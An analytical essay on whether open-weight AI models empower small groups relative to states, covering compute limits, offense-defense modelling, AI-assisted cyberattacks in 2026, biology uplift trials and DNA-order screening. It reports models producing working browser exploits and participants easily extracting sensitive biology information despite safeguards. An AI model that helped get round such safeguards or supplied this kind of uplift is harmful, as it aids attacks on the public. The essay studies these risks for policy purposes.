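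In his worst case, one company or a handful controls the models everyone uses. Those companies could filter what people learn, record what they ask, and refuse to serve anyone the companies or the government disliked. He compares this with credit card companies, which have blocked payments to some journalists. He suggests watching whether training remains a vast undertaking like the Manhattan Project, whether people can run good models on their own machines, and whether open models stay healthy. The last two have gone roughly as he hoped since he wrote. But training a leading model is still a vast undertaking, so people who download a model depend on a few companies for the next one.

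The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once people can run strong models on local hardware, nobody can enforce safeguards or detect misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The lack of oversight that alarms the association also provides the privacy Stanley describes, because no company sees what the user asks.

Whether to welcome the spread of model weights depends largely on how much damage one user can do. Stanley mentions the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that nuclear power requires central control because it is dangerous, while solar power does not. But Stanley says almost nothing about people using models to cause mass harm, so he never has to decide whether a language model is more like nuclear power or solar power. People who fear the spread often do not discuss the power that a successful ban would give to whoever enforced it.

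Gomes objects to restrictions on practical grounds. Only 39 countries have large commercial public cloud data centres, and most countries cannot train a leading model, so open weights are their main way to have AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expects users to move to places where nobody monitors them. That is plausible for businesses and schools, which want a model that works and would accept some monitoring, but a terrorist group would avoid a monitored service whatever the rules were.

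The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that trying to stop the spread of model weights as states did with nuclear weapons would probably intrude on far more people and achieve less. The nuclear effort took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a physical bottleneck to control.

The two camps also disagree about whether attackers or defenders would make better use of open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the campaign group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital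 can adapt. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations like his own, whose skilled engineers can start using a new model at once. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk do not so far cover open models, which, unlike closed ones, no government can withdraw if a review comes too late.

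## What a small group gains from a capable model

When a small group downloads a capable model, every government can download it too. The richest governments and companies also have better models and far more chips to run them on. Their advantage matters if, as AI Frontiers argues, the value of AI rises gradually with performance instead of being all or nothing like a bomb's.

This describes rivals well, since each needs to be better than the other. A group that wants to commit one particular crime needs only a model that is good enough for that, so AI's value to the group can jump suddenly even if it rises gradually for a state. A model that gets a beginner through nine steps out of ten may be useless if the beginner cannot do the tenth. A slightly better model that manages the tenth is very valuable to that beginner, even if other people have much better ones.

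AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. But that would almost certainly be a government or a company with an enormous amount of compute, so an all-or-nothing advantage of this kind would favour those who are already powerful.

### How many copies each side can run

The number of chips a user has limits how many copies of a model they can run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025. The estimate measures text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. If each user wants at least 35 tokens a second, the chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only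 about 500 million for requests in which the model has to keep a very long text in view, as agents do on long tasks.

At the lower figure, one chip produces about 147 tokens a second, enough for four agents. A group with a single server of eight chips could therefore run about 34 agents. A large firm or a state with 100,000 chips could run 420,000 copies of the same model, but it would probably use a better one. Suppose that the better model needs five times as many chips for each copy. Suppose also that it finishes a certain kind of hard task 93 per cent of the time, while the group's model finishes it half the time. (CAISI's results imply a gap of that size between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.)

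| | Small group | Large firm or state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 100,000 |
| Copies running at once | 34 | 84,000 |
| Chance that a copy finishes the task | 50% | 93% |
| Tasks finished if every copy tries one | 17 | about 78,000 |

The firm does about 4,600 times as much work as the group. The example overstates the group's output, because Epoch AI's figures are for racks of 72 linked chips, which run large models more efficiently than one server does.

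The number of AI agents the world can run is growing quickly. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of those agents will be in a few places. About 72 per cent of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a group had kept the same eight chips over that year, its share of the world's agents would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

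These counts are a poor measure of how useful the agents are. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and stressed that they could do only some of the tasks that people do. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel greatly increases what AI can do. If he is right, a state with 84,000 copies is well ahead of a group with 34, but its advantage in capability is far smaller than the ratio of those numbers.

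A small budget buys more than it used to for some purposes. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell by only about half each year, and it was very sensitive to the tests used to measure quality. A small group can therefore get last year's results cheaply, but may pay as much as before for the best results on long, difficult work. Renting the largest models could also become more expensive, because Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold.

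Criminals can avoid some of these costs by using stolen accounts or other people's chips, so the limit on inference is looser for them than for an honest small business. They still cannot get anything like a state's capacity without someone noticing the bill.

### When a few copies are enough

If an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a computer system, while the defender has to consider all of them, 34 agents might be enough, and the defender's 84,000 would be less of an advantage than they appear.

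Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out when this is true. They consider what happens to an attacker's chances as both sides put more effort in. One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are faults in software that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let *N* be the number of faults in a system, and suppose that the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The number of zero days that the attacker can expect is

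*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are ten faults and an attacker and a defender find one each, the attacker has an average of 0.9 zero days. The average rises to 2.5 if they find five each, then falls to 0.9 at nine each and zero at ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two mostly find different faults, but it later helps the defender, because few faults are left that only the attacker could know about.

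The same formula gives the effort that an attacker needs to expect one zero day. With 100 faults:

| Faults the defender finds | Faults the attacker must find | Defender's effort compared with attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 9 times |
| 50 | 2 | 25 times |
| 90 | 10 | 9 times |
| 99 | 100 | about the same |

In the middle of the table, a small attacker can get past a defender who works 25 times as hard, but at the bottom it has to work as hard as the defender. A state's thousands of extra agents therefore help most when they can find nearly everything, and surprisingly little if they find only half.

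Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops at a gap in a thin line, but there is no gap if the defender has enough troops to hold the whole border. They think the pattern may also apply to defence against drone swarms, but probably not to missile defence. In 2019 they called the short-term effect of tools that automatically find software flaws "ambiguous". Better tools might help attackers first, but they might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. That second effect may be stronger now that an attacker and a software company can use the same open model.

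In the model, a fault is harmless once the defender has found it, but this is often untrue because someone still has to write a repair and every user has to install it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of a web browser for about $1,000 each. The developer had already repaired the faults, but the repairs had not yet reached users. Many small organisations cannot shorten this delay as large ones can, so the defenders whose software nobody updates most need a state's help.

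O'Keefe argues in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offense and defense, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. A weapon that makes attack easy might frighten everyone into peace. O'Keefe is responding to people who doubt that new technology changes the balance at all, because the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend.

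### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

The best evidence on what small groups do with AI comes from computer crime. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

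Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count, and a single campaign against widely used software can produce hundreds of reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

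Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and again in September, and found no detectable increase. The September poll was too early to cover most of the autumn's attacks, and a survey of households would also miss many attacks on companies.

The rise in the number of attackers or attacks looks real, but a state has a different kind of power in this field. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four zero days, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. An open model that can produce attacks for $1,000 each makes part of such an operation much cheaper. But the attackers also had to know exactly which machines the plant used and how to damage them without being noticed. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges like Iran's, which a criminal gang with GLM-5.3 does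 not have.

The NCSC expected this division. In an assessment of the period to 2027, it judged that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would adapt models they could buy or download. States also remain the main danger to essential services. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and its chief executive said it linked about 75 per cent of them to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Those figures end before the autumn, so they cannot show whether the share has since changed.

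AI companies see some misuse directly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's records, notes that attackers' use of Anthropic's models for fraudulent emails fell by 8.6 per cent, perhaps because they had moved to using AI in the attacks themselves. The firm also notes that Anthropic can see only its own customers. The most careful criminals have good reason to use an open model, which no company monitors, so records like these probably miss them.

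If nearly all the attacks depended on neglected precautions, the gain to small groups should be reversible. But security agencies have been recommending the same precautions for decades. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff was already an easy target for a skilled attacker. It was protected partly because skilled attackers had limited time, and agents have eased that limit.

### Trials with beginners in biology

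Biology is the field where one success could do the most harm, and several teams have tested whether models help people who know little about it. In a controlled trial of uplift, some participants get a model and the internet, the others get only the internet, and the organisers compare the results.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial, which it described in the model's system card, the safety report published with the model. Participants, eight to ten in each group, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. Because the groups were so small, each average had a margin of about 13 points either way. The scores reflect how good the plans looked to a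 grader, and nobody had to carry one out.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets with expert results, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

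In the most informative trial, held in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience tried a series of tasks that stood in for the practical work of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that four of the 77 participants with models completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The participants with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On the task with the largest difference, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were compatible with anything from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as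 likely.

Too few people finished for the trial to have had much chance of detecting an effect on the whole series, so the result does not prove that models do not help. If ten of the 77 participants with a model had finished instead of four, their completion rate would have been twice the other group's, but the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The trial does show that the work is hard, since about 94 per cent of participants failed to finish, with or without a model.

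The three trials suggest that models help beginners a great deal with plans and problems on a screen, and much less at the laboratory bench. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a beginner can read good advice and still spoil the experiment. But the results are already old. Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to OpenAI's best model of August 2025. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. A group can now get roughly the same model capability as the laboratory volunteers had, free and unsupervised. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with the strongest current models.

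Unlike the volunteers, who were given a prepared laboratory, a terrorist group would also have to find its own premises and keep its work secret. But it might have years rather than a few weeks, and it could recruit someone with a degree. Beginners are probably not the people to worry about most, because a trained biologist who is missing one piece of knowledge may gain more from a model than a beginner would. The trials were not designed to measure that.

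### What developers decided

Developers have had to act before the evidence was clear. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including filters for questions about biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but treated the agent as if it could. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial's best estimate is lower, though its margin of error includes a doubling.

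These precautions work only on hosted models. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The altered model did less well than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better than other open models, so the company went ahead with the release. The test was serious, but if every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the existing ones, each release can pass while the danger from open models keeps rising.

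### Barriers after the model

A person with good advice still needs materials, equipment and skill. If somebody could withhold one of these as governments withhold uranium, it would matter less who had the model.

The most promising candidate for an equivalent to fissile material is made-to-order DNA. Many laboratories now buy the genetic material for their experiments from specialised companies instead of making it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that says it represents about 80 per cent of the market, compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening is cheap and inconveniences very few honest customers.

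Screening of DNA orders has been patchy. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a stricter replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the end of 2025, federal law still did not require private suppliers to screen orders. A company that screens carefully bears the cost and loses customers to companies that don't, and Amodei fears the same will happen to AI companies that put filters on their models.

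The table applies the seven conditions for a chokepoint to made-to-order DNA and to the other two inputs.

| Condition | Made-to-order DNA | Laboratory skill | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needs this kind of input | Only for some organisms | Yes | Yes |
| No substitute | No: natural samples | Partly: automation may replace it | No: many machines will do |
| Hard to make | Partly, and less each year | Yes: it takes practice | No |
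| Few makers | Partly: dozens of companies | No | No |
| Giving it away leaves less | Partly: laboratories can copy it | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can notice it | Yes, if the seller checks | Rarely | Rarely |
| Dangerous form separable | Mostly | No | No |

DNA does well on the last condition, which AI chips and encryption both fail. A supplier can compare an order with known dangerous sequences without learning much else about the customer's business. Substitutes and the growing number of makers weaken DNA as a barrier. Laboratories can already buy small machines that make DNA in-house. Unless manufacturers build the same checks into these machines, screening will cover less of the supply every year.

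Skill appears to be the strongest barrier at present, since 144 of 153 people did not finish. But it is not a chokepoint, because no one controls it. Universities teach it to thousands of people a year for good reasons, and robots are taking over some of the work. Some companies now run experiments for remote customers. They could screen requests, as DNA suppliers can, so automation might turn part of this skill into a service that companies can refuse to sell.

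If a model multiplies the chance of success by *k*, screening has to stop a share 1 − 1/*k* of attempts to keep the overall risk where it was. That share is 29 per cent for the ratio in the laboratory trial (1.4), 60 per cent for Anthropic's trial (2.5) and 76 per cent for the computer trial (4.2). None of these ratios measures the chance of a real attack, and screening would do best against beginners, who are the least dangerous. Still, screening could stop these shares of attempts if nearly every supplier used it, but not if 36 suppliers out of 38 fill the order.

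Fissile material was a stronger barrier than any in biology, because no amount of skill can replace it. Each barrier in biology only lowers the odds of success, and a group that gets past all of them once could start an epidemic that spreads without further effort. The group would then be able to destroy as much as a state can, but it would still have very little of a state's bargaining power.

### Resilience or restriction

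Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm from any source. They doubt that anyone can make a model itself safe against misuse, because the model lacks the information needed to identify it. A request to write a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. The email system that carries ten thousand copies of the message can detect fraud more easily, so they would put the defence there.

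They also think restricting models would itself do harm. A few companies would supply everyone, so a fault in one company's model would affect all its users at once. Defenders would also lose tools. Programs that search for software faults are as useful to attackers as to defenders, but security improved because the people who write software had them too.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, takes nearly the opposite view. They want governments to treat advanced chips much like fissile material, tracking where each one is and stopping smugglers. They also want developers to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models the public can use. They do not assume that good uses will balance bad ones. In biology, attackers have the advantage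 because a disease spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine, and the operators of power and water systems are slow to repair their software. They add that the United States and China share an interest in keeping such abilities from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the bomb.

The cyber evidence mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Restriction had already failed, since the attackers were using open models and resold accounts, and ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders win only when they cover almost everything, which is another reason to let them have good tools. But software companies could get most of this benefit if they had the strongest models a few months before the public, which is a mild form of restriction.

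Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a stronger case in biology. Resilience usually improves through failure, as when a bank loses money to fraud, finds out how and closes the gap. Learning this way is acceptable for fraud but terrible for epidemics. Open models are also likely to catch up in far less time than it takes to develop a new vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can cope with many small harms better than with one very large one.

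The danger is greater in biology, but restricting access to AI works no better there. Tracking chips would not recover any copies of Kimi K2.6. For models that are already public, the remaining controls are on DNA, laboratories and the people who work in them. Screening DNA orders restricts access, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would like, and puts the defence close to the harmful act, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It also does not depend on which model the customer consulted.
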